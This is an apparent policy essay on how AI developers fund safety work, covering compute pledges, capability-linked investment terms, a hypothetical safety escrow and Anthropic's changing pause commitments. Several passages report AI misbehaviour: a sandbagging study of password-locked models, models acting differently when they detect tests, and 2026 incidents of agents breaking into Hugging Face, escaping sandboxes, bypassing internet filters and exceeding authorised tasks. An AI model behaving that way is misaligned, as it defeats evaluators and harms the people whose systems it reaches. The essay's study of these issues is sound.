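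The words "to date" made OpenAI's promise much smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and tripled that every year, roughly the rate at which it says its capacity grew between 2023 and 2025. Over four years it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. Safety would get 0.5% of that compute if the promise meant 20 units in total, or 2% if it meant 20 units every year. OpenAI didn't explain which it meant, or whether most of the compute could come in the last year.

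In the summer of 2024, OpenAI described the promise differently in a reply to US senators who had asked about it. The company said it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that it had always meant safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI did say in the original announcement that many teams would contribute, which gives this account some support. But the purpose stated then was to control systems more intelligent than people, which is much narrower than safety in general, a category that can include filters on today's products.

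The wider definition would be far easier to meet. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would take up 20 of every 120 units of computing, or about 17% of the total. The monitoring is valuable, and OpenAI has not presented it as a way of keeping its 2023 promise. But a company could count such monitoring toward a 20% target and meet most of it without doing any research on how to control more capable systems.

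OpenAI's promise was only an earmark under the five tests for ring-fencing. The company set the amount as a percentage of a total it did not publish, and its managers decided who received chips and could reverse that decision on their own. If OpenAI had become insolvent, the team would have had no claim on its computing contracts. Nobody outside the company had a clear right to enforce the promise, and the team's leaders could do little more than complain and resign. A quarterly schedule of chip hours, checked by an outside auditor, would at least have shown within months that the company was falling behind.

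OpenAI's later commitments mostly concern safeguards and access rather than a specific amount of money. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to give outside developers and researchers $100 million worth of computing to build defences. That was less than 0.1% of what OpenAI had raised in March, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request when Jacobs wrote *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The following month, OpenAI set out steps to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

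OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This access could help the evaluators find neglected risks, but they can't tell from it whether OpenAI spends enough on fixing them. California's attorney general sued the company in the same week, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Both sides would have better evidence on that point if OpenAI regularly published its safety spending.

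No comparable share is publicly known for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. All three publish some safety research or rules for testing their models, but neither these publications nor the groups' consolidated accounts show how much money or computing goes into this work.

### The AI Safety Fund

Developers can also fund safety research outside their companies. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors and more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry body founded by the four companies, says in *AI Safety Fund* that the money supports independent research on reducing risks to public safety and on standard tests that outsiders can run. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

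A sum of $10 million is tiny beside what the developers themselves spend. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $10 million about every two hours on running its business. If the rough estimate of $356 million for half a year is right, it spends $10 million on computing for safety about every five days. Governments also pay for alignment research, but that money comes from taxpayers rather than from the companies that create the risk.

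A small fund can still support work that developers have little reason to do, such as research showing that one of their own tests is unreliable. To do this, it needs some distance from the companies. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close. Grantees now apply to an organisation whose members make the models they study. The Forum may still fund critical projects, but an outside manager with a fixed term would make it easier to dismiss any suspicion that such projects are being rejected.

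### Whether developers should spend a fixed share

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A version published in *Science* the following year included an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

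A fixed share has practical advantages over a fixed sum. It grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's pledge, which covered only the compute it had secured "to date". It also prevents managers from cutting safety faster than other research in a bad year. And if every developer accepted the same share, none would fall behind its rivals by paying for safety. If Anthropic had devoted a third of its research compute to safety in the first half of 2026 instead of 6%, that compute would have cost about $2 billion instead of $356 million, not counting salaries.

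Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an auditor-verified cap on the share of a developer's compute used for capability research, rather than a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

In their example, an imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for research that doesn't increase capabilities. After the change, it uses 19% and 11%. Research that doesn't increase capabilities rises from 6% of the research total to 37%, more than Bengio and Hinton's third, although its compute less than triples. Most of the change in share comes from the fall in capability research, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. A developer could thus reach a one-third share mainly by doing less capability research,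 which would also slow the growth of the risk. Without a cap, it could reach the same share while expanding both kinds of research, and might still build dangerous models just as quickly.

The think tank IFP suggests waiting for evidence of danger before shifting resources. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, incentives would encourage it to shift resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI. This avoids moving resources too early, but the company would have to find researchers and projects quickly. Spending a modest fixed share of resources on safety research from the start would keep a team ready.

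Companies could defeat any of these rules by relabelling their work. A team that makes a coding model more reliable could call the whole project safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather miscount harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. To limit disputes, they would largely ignore work that uses little computing. If the line still proved too hard to draw, they would consider counting even narrow safety work as capability research. That might suit a cap on capability research, but then no one could measure whether a company had met a minimum for safety research.

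Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips. An auditor would randomly select perhaps 30 projects that the company had not counted as capability research, with large projects more likely to be chosen, and descriptions of them would be published. A company that hid a big training run under a harmless name would therefore risk exposure. They also want the figures reported in financial disclosures or under regulation, where false statements carry real penalties. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to enforce a 15% cap fairly well. But if the 6% refers to all compute, it is larger than the 4% that safety received at Anthropic on the rough estimate above, so enforcing a safety minimum would require more precise checks.

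Diminishing returns are a better reason to doubt the one-third figure. The extra $1.6 billion or so for Anthropic's half-year would pay for about 90,000 projects like the one its agents carried out, at $18,000 each. People would still have to choose worthwhile questions and check the answers, and experienced safety researchers are scarce. A company forced to spend the money at once would probably waste some of it. But it could raise the share over several years, and some useful experiments are expensive, such as training a large model in two ways to see which version behaves better. Leike's complaint about compute also suggests that OpenAI was far from running out of useful safety work in 2024.

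Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI follow human wishes, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Under Anthropic's rule, such work would count as capability research if it served both purposes equally, while Larsen and Dean would count it that way if it increased capabilities at all.

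A strict rule for what counts as safety research is better for setting a target, because a minimum share is most useful for research that developers have little commercial reason to fund. Critics can fairly object that such a rule undervalues some of the most useful safety research and might push companies towards projects with no practical application. Publishing a broader count alongside the strict one would show how much safety work a company does in total.

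## Finance that depends on what a model can do

Capability-linked finance is money whose release, price or ownership changes when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Unlike a commitment to devote a fixed share of research to safety, it would respond to how dangerous a developer's newest model is. An investor might promise another $1 billion once a model can do a month of an engineer's work unaided, or hold back $1 billion until the developer has safeguards suited to such a model.

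Few contracts fit this definition, because most conditions in AI finance depend on the business and not the model. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has a trigger based on the company's valuation, and the interest on Anthropic's credit line depends on its credit rating. Amazon made up to $20 billion of its investment in Anthropic depend on commercial milestones, according to a CNBC report that Augment cites. Other deals depend on how many data centres are running. These measures often rise with capability, since better models attract customers. But a developer can double its revenue with a cheaper model that is no more capable, or build a model that earns nothing because it is too dangerous to sell.

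### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The longest-running example concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would have no commercial rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened. As a safeguard, the clause kept the most powerful systems away from an investor and under a board with a public mission, but it did not require those systems to be safe.

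Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the charter's wording was too loose for a contract worth billions. He cites a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this test depended on profit rather than ability, a narrow product that sold extremely well might have passed it, while a system that could outperform most scientists might have failed if nobody had found a way to charge enough for it.

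In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Windows Central, OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Press reports put the share at 20%. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, ending the payments a year earlier would have saved it $10 billion. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. The panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI's board judge a claim from which the company would profit, but the companies did not announce who would sit on it or what tests it would use.

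Microsoft also gained some protection against the clause. OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Only Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would still end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would face limits on computing power. Those limits were far above what was used to train the leading models of the time.

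Six months later, the companies dropped most of the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. They are clearly right about the revenue share, but OpenAI did not mention the rights to research methods, so a small part of the clause may still apply to them.

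Microsoft and OpenAI had seven years, skilled lawyers and a strong interest in defining AGI well. They tried a broad description, a profit figure and a panel of experts, then chose a date and a cap because these offered "long-term clarity". Anyone who wants to tie money to a level of capability will probably have similar trouble, though a narrower test than AGI would be easier to write.

### Amazon's $35 billion and Nvidia's $100 billion

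In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, shows that Amazon owed $15 billion on 31 March. It would owe the other $35 billion once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon removed the definition of the milestones from the public copy of the contract.

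The Information reported that reaching AGI could be one of the conditions for Amazon's payment to OpenAI. GeekWire doubts it, because Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". His remark does not settle the question, because this milestone would have triggered a payment rather than ended a deal. The published terms gave OpenAI two business days to tell Amazon that it had met the milestone, and Amazon had to pay within five business days of the notice. The terms did not mention an outside panel, although the undisclosed definition of the milestone may have included one.

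The contract also fixed the price at about $687.69 a share, whenever Amazon paid. If a breakthrough had doubled the value of OpenAI's shares, Amazon would have received $70 billion worth of them for $35 billion. The milestone therefore made OpenAI's funding more certain but didn't get it a better price, and much of the profit from a more capable model would have gone to Amazon. Under the published terms, neither company would have earned anything extra by making the model safer. Amazon could refuse to pay after certain "specified events", which it also removed from the public copy. These might have included a serious safety failure.

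PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the remainder in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, even though OpenAI had not gone public. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, OpenAI had not made the required technical breakthrough either, and Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. The new contract allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI. Microsoft had earlier considered suing over the partnership.

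Amazon could do this because the contract let it buy the shares early. The two companies could also change or waive any term by written agreement, and nobody else had a right to enforce the contract. This freedom does no harm when a condition is meant to protect the investor, who can judge whether it still needs protection. But it would defeat a condition meant to protect the public, because both companies might want to waive it.

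In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, so each gigawatt would have brought in up to $10 billion on average. The payments would have depended on how much computing capacity OpenAI deployed, not on what its models could do or how safe they were. This would have rewarded building quickly, because a pause that delayed new data centres would also have delayed Nvidia's money.

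The plan never became a binding contract. That December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the companies had not completed a final agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, chief executive Jensen Huang said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026). By March he thought the full investment was "probably not in the cards", citing OpenAI's plan to go public (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment*, 2026). Nvidia had joined OpenAI's February funding round with $30 billion, months before the first gigawatt was due.

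### Holding money back until safeguards are ready

An investor could reverse the terms of these deals and withhold money when a model becomes dangerous, until the developer has suitable safeguards. Developers already make conditional promises when they set capability thresholds, but they don't attach money to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments". Twelve companies had published policies on frontier safety by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A developer that breaks its own policy may lose trust, but it does not automatically lose funding.

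AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* contains one of the few proposals to link the interest a developer pays to its safety. It concerns catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but can lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety, so a careful company would get cheaper cover. The same formula would work for an ordinary loan. For instance, a bank could charge a developer 6% and add one percentage point for as long as an outside inspector found its safeguards inadequate.

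*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues more broadly that investors could reward developers for reducing risk. It estimates that if 1% of assets under management were used to encourage responsible AI, this could mobilise about $330 billion. By comparison, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023. The paper concedes that the two sums are not comparable. Open Philanthropy's money pays for research, but when a pension fund buys shares in a safer company, the money goes to the previous owner of those shares and the company may receive nothing.

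No AI developer is publicly known to have raised money on terms like these, so the best evidence comes from another field. A sustainability-linked bond pays investors more interest if the company that issued it misses an environmental or social target. The Italian electricity company Enel sold the first one in 2019, with an interest rate that would rise by 0.25 percentage points if the company did not have enough renewable power by the end of 2021. Enel met that target but missed one for 2023, when it emitted 160 grams of carbon dioxide for each kilowatt-hour it generated instead of 148, and had to pay the higher rate on several bonds. Enel blamed the energy crisis, when Italy's government wanted more electricity from coal.

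The bonds worked as written, but the penalty was small. An extra 0.25 percentage points costs €2.5 million a year on €1 billion of debt, which is unlikely to change how a large electricity company runs its power stations. *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) compared such bonds with ordinary ones and found that investors accepted lower interest in return for the promise. The average saving was larger than the penalty for breaking it, so a company could miss its target and still pay less than it would have on an ordinary bond.

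A safety-linked loan could easily have the same flaw. If Anthropic borrowed all $15 billion available on its credit line, a penalty of 0.25 percentage points would cost it $37.5 million a year. Safeguards and delayed sales for a powerful model could cost far more, in which case a developer would rather pay the penalty. Lenders could raise the penalty, but it would have to be ten percentage points to cost $1.5 billion a year on that loan. Withholding the loan itself is more promising because it puts the whole sum at stake, not just some of the interest.

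### An invented example with $5 billion in escrow

The developer, investors and amounts in this example are invented. Investors agree to buy $20 billion of new shares in the developer. They pay the developer $15 billion at once and put the remaining $5 billion into an escrow account at a bank. An outside evaluator then tests the developer's next model to see whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If the model falls below the agreed threshold, the bank releases the $5 billion. If the model reaches the threshold, the bank releases the money only after the evaluator confirms that the developer has the safeguards the contract requires.

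Suppose the model reaches the threshold. The developer spends $0.8 billion on safeguards and loses another $0.7 billion in profit by delaying the release, so an honest result costs it $1.5 billion. The developer could avoid this cost by making the model look weaker than it is, since a low result releases the money immediately. If the evaluator catches the deception, however, the developer still bears the $1.5 billion cost and may also face a penalty.

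With C as the cost of honesty, F as the penalty and p as the chance of getting caught, understating the model's capability pays when:

p × (C + F) < C

The table applies this to two evaluators. One has little access to the model and a 10% chance of catching the deception, and the other has full access and a 50% chance. The penalty is either nothing or the loss of the $5 billion in escrow.

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty | Expected cost of understating | Compared with honesty at $1.5 billion |
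|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | $0.15 billion | Developer gains $1.35 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $0.65 billion | Developer gains $0.85 billion |
| 50% | None | $0.75 billion | Developer gains $0.75 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $3.25 billion | Developer loses $1.75 billion |

Deterring a developer from understating what its model can do takes both a good evaluator and a large penalty. With $5 billion at stake, understating stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 23%. With the weaker evaluator, the penalty would have to exceed $13.5 billion, far more than the account holds. These figures leave out lawsuits and reputational damage, which would discourage deception further. They also leave out the public harm from a dangerous model sold without safeguards, because the developer would not bear most of it.

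The penalty is real only if the developer loses the $5 billion. If the investors take back their cash and the developer keeps the unsold shares, it can sell them a week later, provided other investors are eager to buy, and lose little except time. For the full penalty to apply, the investors must receive all their shares at the start, and the forfeited cash must go to someone else, such as an independent trust for safety research. As shareholders, the investors would then share in the loss, which would give them a reason to make sure the developer was honest.

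How the developer chooses and pays the evaluator affects the chance of detection. An evaluator that depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to test less thoroughly, much like a rating agency paid by the borrower. The two sides could instead name the evaluator in the contract, pay it from the escrow account whatever it finds, and agree that neither can dismiss it alone. The evaluator would also need a version of the model without the usual filters, because a model that refuses to answer dangerous questions may still be capable of answering them.

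A harsh penalty can backfire when a developer makes an honest mistake. Suppose it learns after receiving the money that its model was above the threshold all along. Reporting this would cost it $6.5 billion, including the penalty, while staying silent with a 50% chance of getting caught would mean an expected loss of $3.25 billion, so it has a reason to hide the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests "safe harbor" rules that would reduce penalties for companies that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and fix them. With no penalty for prompt disclosure, reporting would cost $1.5 billion, less than the expected loss from staying silent. The paper excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases, which would stop a developer from lying first and confessing only when it was about to be caught.

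The contract could also release the money from escrow only after the evaluator has confirmed the safeguards, whatever the model can do, so that a developer would not gain access to it by hiding the model's abilities in tests. But the developer would sometimes spend money on safeguards for a model that did not need them, and it would have a stronger reason to exaggerate how well they worked. This version suits a developer that expects to cross the threshold soon.

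### Vague thresholds, weak tests and impatient investors

The history of the AGI clause supports the objection that thresholds are too vague for contracts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers a more direct alternative, in which a company or regulator states how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The paper recommends that companies use such limits to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. It also warns that risk thresholds could encourage artificially low estimates. Holding $5 billion in escrow would strengthen that incentive.

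An investor can make a capability threshold precise enough by writing the test into the contract, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark. The developer must not be able to change the test later by rewriting its own safety policy. Amazon's agreement already has a similar protection. It borrows definitions from another contract with OpenAI, but changes to those definitions do not affect the agreement unless Amazon consents. However, a fixed test can become outdated as the main danger changes, like the narrow trust deed discussed earlier.

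A precise test can still give the wrong result if the developer does not try hard to make the model succeed. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but 50 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Weak instructions or missing software tools can also lower the score, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether the developer chose them on purpose. In work that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites, Schuett argued that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. He wanted developers to have internal auditors to check whether they kept their own safety commitments. Internal auditors would see more than an outside evaluator, but they would work for the company that was waiting for the money.

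Deliberate deception is also technically possible. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password, while keeping their general abilities. An evaluator could try to uncover hidden abilities by training the model further on the same kind of task, but this requires deep access to the model and more time.

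A model may also change its behaviour during a test without the developer planning it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously in a test than with customers, even an honest developer and a careful evaluator will get a misleading result. In the invented example, a drop in the chance of detection from 50% to 20% would make understatement profitable again. The contract could release half of the $5 billion after the test and the rest after a year of use, because evidence from real customers is harder to fake. However, the developer would have less cash in the meantime, and the model could cause a disaster long before the year is over.

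The hardest problem is that investors may not want such a contract, since most of them gain from a quick release. An investor who insists on escrow may lose the deal to one who does not, especially when a developer can raise tens of billions of dollars from others. SoftBank made funding conditional on a change at OpenAI, but it wanted larger profits for itself. A safety condition would have a better chance if several of the largest investors adopted the same one, or if a developer offered it to show that its promises were serious.

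Investors who sign such a contract might later no longer want to enforce it. If a rival released a powerful model, the developer and its shareholders could all want the $5 billion immediately, and under terms like Amazon's they could waive the test by agreeing in writing. A safety escrow would therefore need a third party who must consent to any change, such as the trustees who would receive the forfeited money. The third party would need the right to sue if the bank released the funds too early, and should not own shares in the developer.

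## Keeping enough money to pause

A safety escrow can withhold money from a developer, but it does not cover the developer's bills while the developer fixes the problem. A company can afford to stop training or selling a model only if it already has the cash, because investors may be least willing to provide more during a pause. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances to allow for a pause. It later dropped the promise but still paused some of its work in 2026.

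### What a pause costs

Computing bills continue during a pause. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic's minimum commitments are now $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The Google and Microsoft figures are higher than in earlier drafts. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the suppliers deliver it.

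Revenue is much less certain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. If a rival releases a better model during the pause, some customers will switch and may not come back.

New capital can also become scarce. According to UA.News, Google and AMD tie part of their funding for Anthropic to its lease obligations or to when their equipment starts running, so a pause that delayed new data centres could delay that money too. If Anthropic's share price fell, selling shares would dilute existing owners more. To raise $20 billion, Anthropic would need to issue about 241 million shares at the listing price of $83, or about 482 million at half that price.

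How much a developer loses by pausing depends on what it stops. In a training pause, it stops building a more capable model but keeps selling the ones it has. It loses time and the sales the new model would have brought in, but current revenue can continue. Revenue might even rise for a while if the developer uses its training chips to serve customers. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve, according to Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2026 it earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, so the extra chips could bring in a good deal of money. It probably couldn't earn that much on all of them, since some customers would buy more only at a lower price.

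A deployment pause affects sales directly. If the company holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training but earns nothing from the model yet. If it withdraws a model that customers are using, it loses revenue the same day.

A developer can also pause one category of work, such as cybersecurity tests or training in which models use the internet. This may cost very little, but it may stop most of the company's research if nearly all of that research depends on the paused work.

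### What Anthropic promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's proposals on AI safety, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

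In the policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, it would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep the models they already had.

Financially, the promise was only an earmark. Anthropic named no amount, opened no separate account and gave no outsider a right to enforce it. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Still, the promise gave managers a reason to ask, before signing a ten-year contract, whether the company could keep paying if it stopped work.

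By March 2025, Anthropic had rewritten the relevant sections of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In version 2.1, the company still committed to pausing training if a new model needed stronger security than it had in place. It also planned exercises to prepare for such a pause and made one manager, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring the policy had enough resources. But the sections on pausing and governance contain nothing about keeping money in reserve.

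Version 2.1 also contained an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to admit how large that risk was and press the US government to act. The 2023 version had allowed Anthropic to loosen its requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

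In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

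The policy now separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations in some cases where it is confident that other developers are following them too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

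The change matters because Anthropic may soon reach one of the thresholds, as it told investors in November. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets two alternative tests for that threshold, which concerns automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic's own plan for that point includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, checks on Claude's behaviour and a review by an outsider. These measures will cost money, but the plan doesn't include a pause.

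### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Critics felt that he and others had led them to expect voluntary pauses. He replied that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had always relied on government policy to make the commitments work, and had generally allowed for escape clauses. One critic agreed that this was a good point, but quoted a passage in which developers would, if needed, delay development until safeguards were ready. The passage contained no explicit promise to stop alone, but the critic thought it would be odd to read it as meaning "unless others carry on".

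The critic has the stronger case on the wording of Anthropic's 2023 policy. The policy has an exception for an emergency but none for ordinary competition, and the company advertised the pause as its main feature. Karnofsky is more convincing about the policy's purpose, because a policy that many companies copy, and that governments then turn into law, can do more good than one company's decision to stop.

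In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describe their first reaction to the policy as "rather negative", but stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company also agreed to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. This helps when a competitor is more careful than Anthropic, but it does not slow either company when both are careless.

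*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, includes the harsher argument that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable promise, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking it. Otherwise its next promise is less credible. This loss of credibility also affects Anthropic's newer commitments, including the safety goals it now publishes as targets and grades itself against.

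None of this explains why Anthropic had to drop the financial promise. The collective action argument is a reason not to pause alone, but a company would also need cash if all the developers agreed to pause together or a government ordered them to. A developer that could not afford a joint pause would have a strong reason to oppose one. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its commitment to pause alone and still promised to keep enough cash to cover, say, a year of unavoidable costs.

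### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work during 2026. Anthropic's longest known pause affected pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of model weights.

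Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Such caution is meant to prevent the kind of failure described in Anthropic's prospectus. Four models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity test sessions of 10 to 34 hours because an outside testing partner had left the internet connection on. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read a person's private data.

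OpenAI first paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported the two-week pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date its largest run restarted. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

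| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a new base model | More than a month |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
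| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards; it gave no date |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date reported |

Most of these were pauses in training or in one category of work. Only the shelved release kept a new product from customers, and neither company is reported to have withdrawn its main products from sale, so the immediate cost was low.

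Neither company has published what its pauses cost. Anthropic warned investors that pauses can delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but it gave no amount. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 billion a month on all its computing for training, research and internal use. It may have spent $2 billion a month in the third quarter, if those uses kept the same share of its computing costs. These figures are a rough upper limit on the cost of idle chips. The company probably wasted far less, because it delayed one training run and could use the chips for other work. Releasing the new model later may turn out to cost more than the idle chips.

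There is little sign so far that customers punished either company. Zvi writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, even though OpenAI halted part of its training in August. But a training pause affects products months later, so third-quarter sales are too early to settle the question.

### How long Anthropic's cash would last

A company's runway is the time until its cash runs out. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It then received about $79.4 billion from the listing, before fees, and $26 billion from the private placement, for a total of about $237.3 billion. This total excludes bank credit, which lenders might refuse in a crisis, and up to $12.2 billion from the underwriters' option.

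Against this, $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases falls due in the twelve months from 30 September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total up to the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, slightly more than the figure in earlier reports. The remaining $380.9 billion falls due over the following three and a quarter years, an average of about $117 billion a year.

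Anthropic also has to pay for staff, partners and other costs. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, which is its $17.0 billion of revenue plus the operating loss that Rijo reports. The calculation leaves out the roughly $9.9 billion of this that went to compute, because the commitments already include most of the company's computing. Counting both would more than double the first-year shortfall when revenue is flat. The other $7.7 billion a quarter comes to about $31 billion a year.

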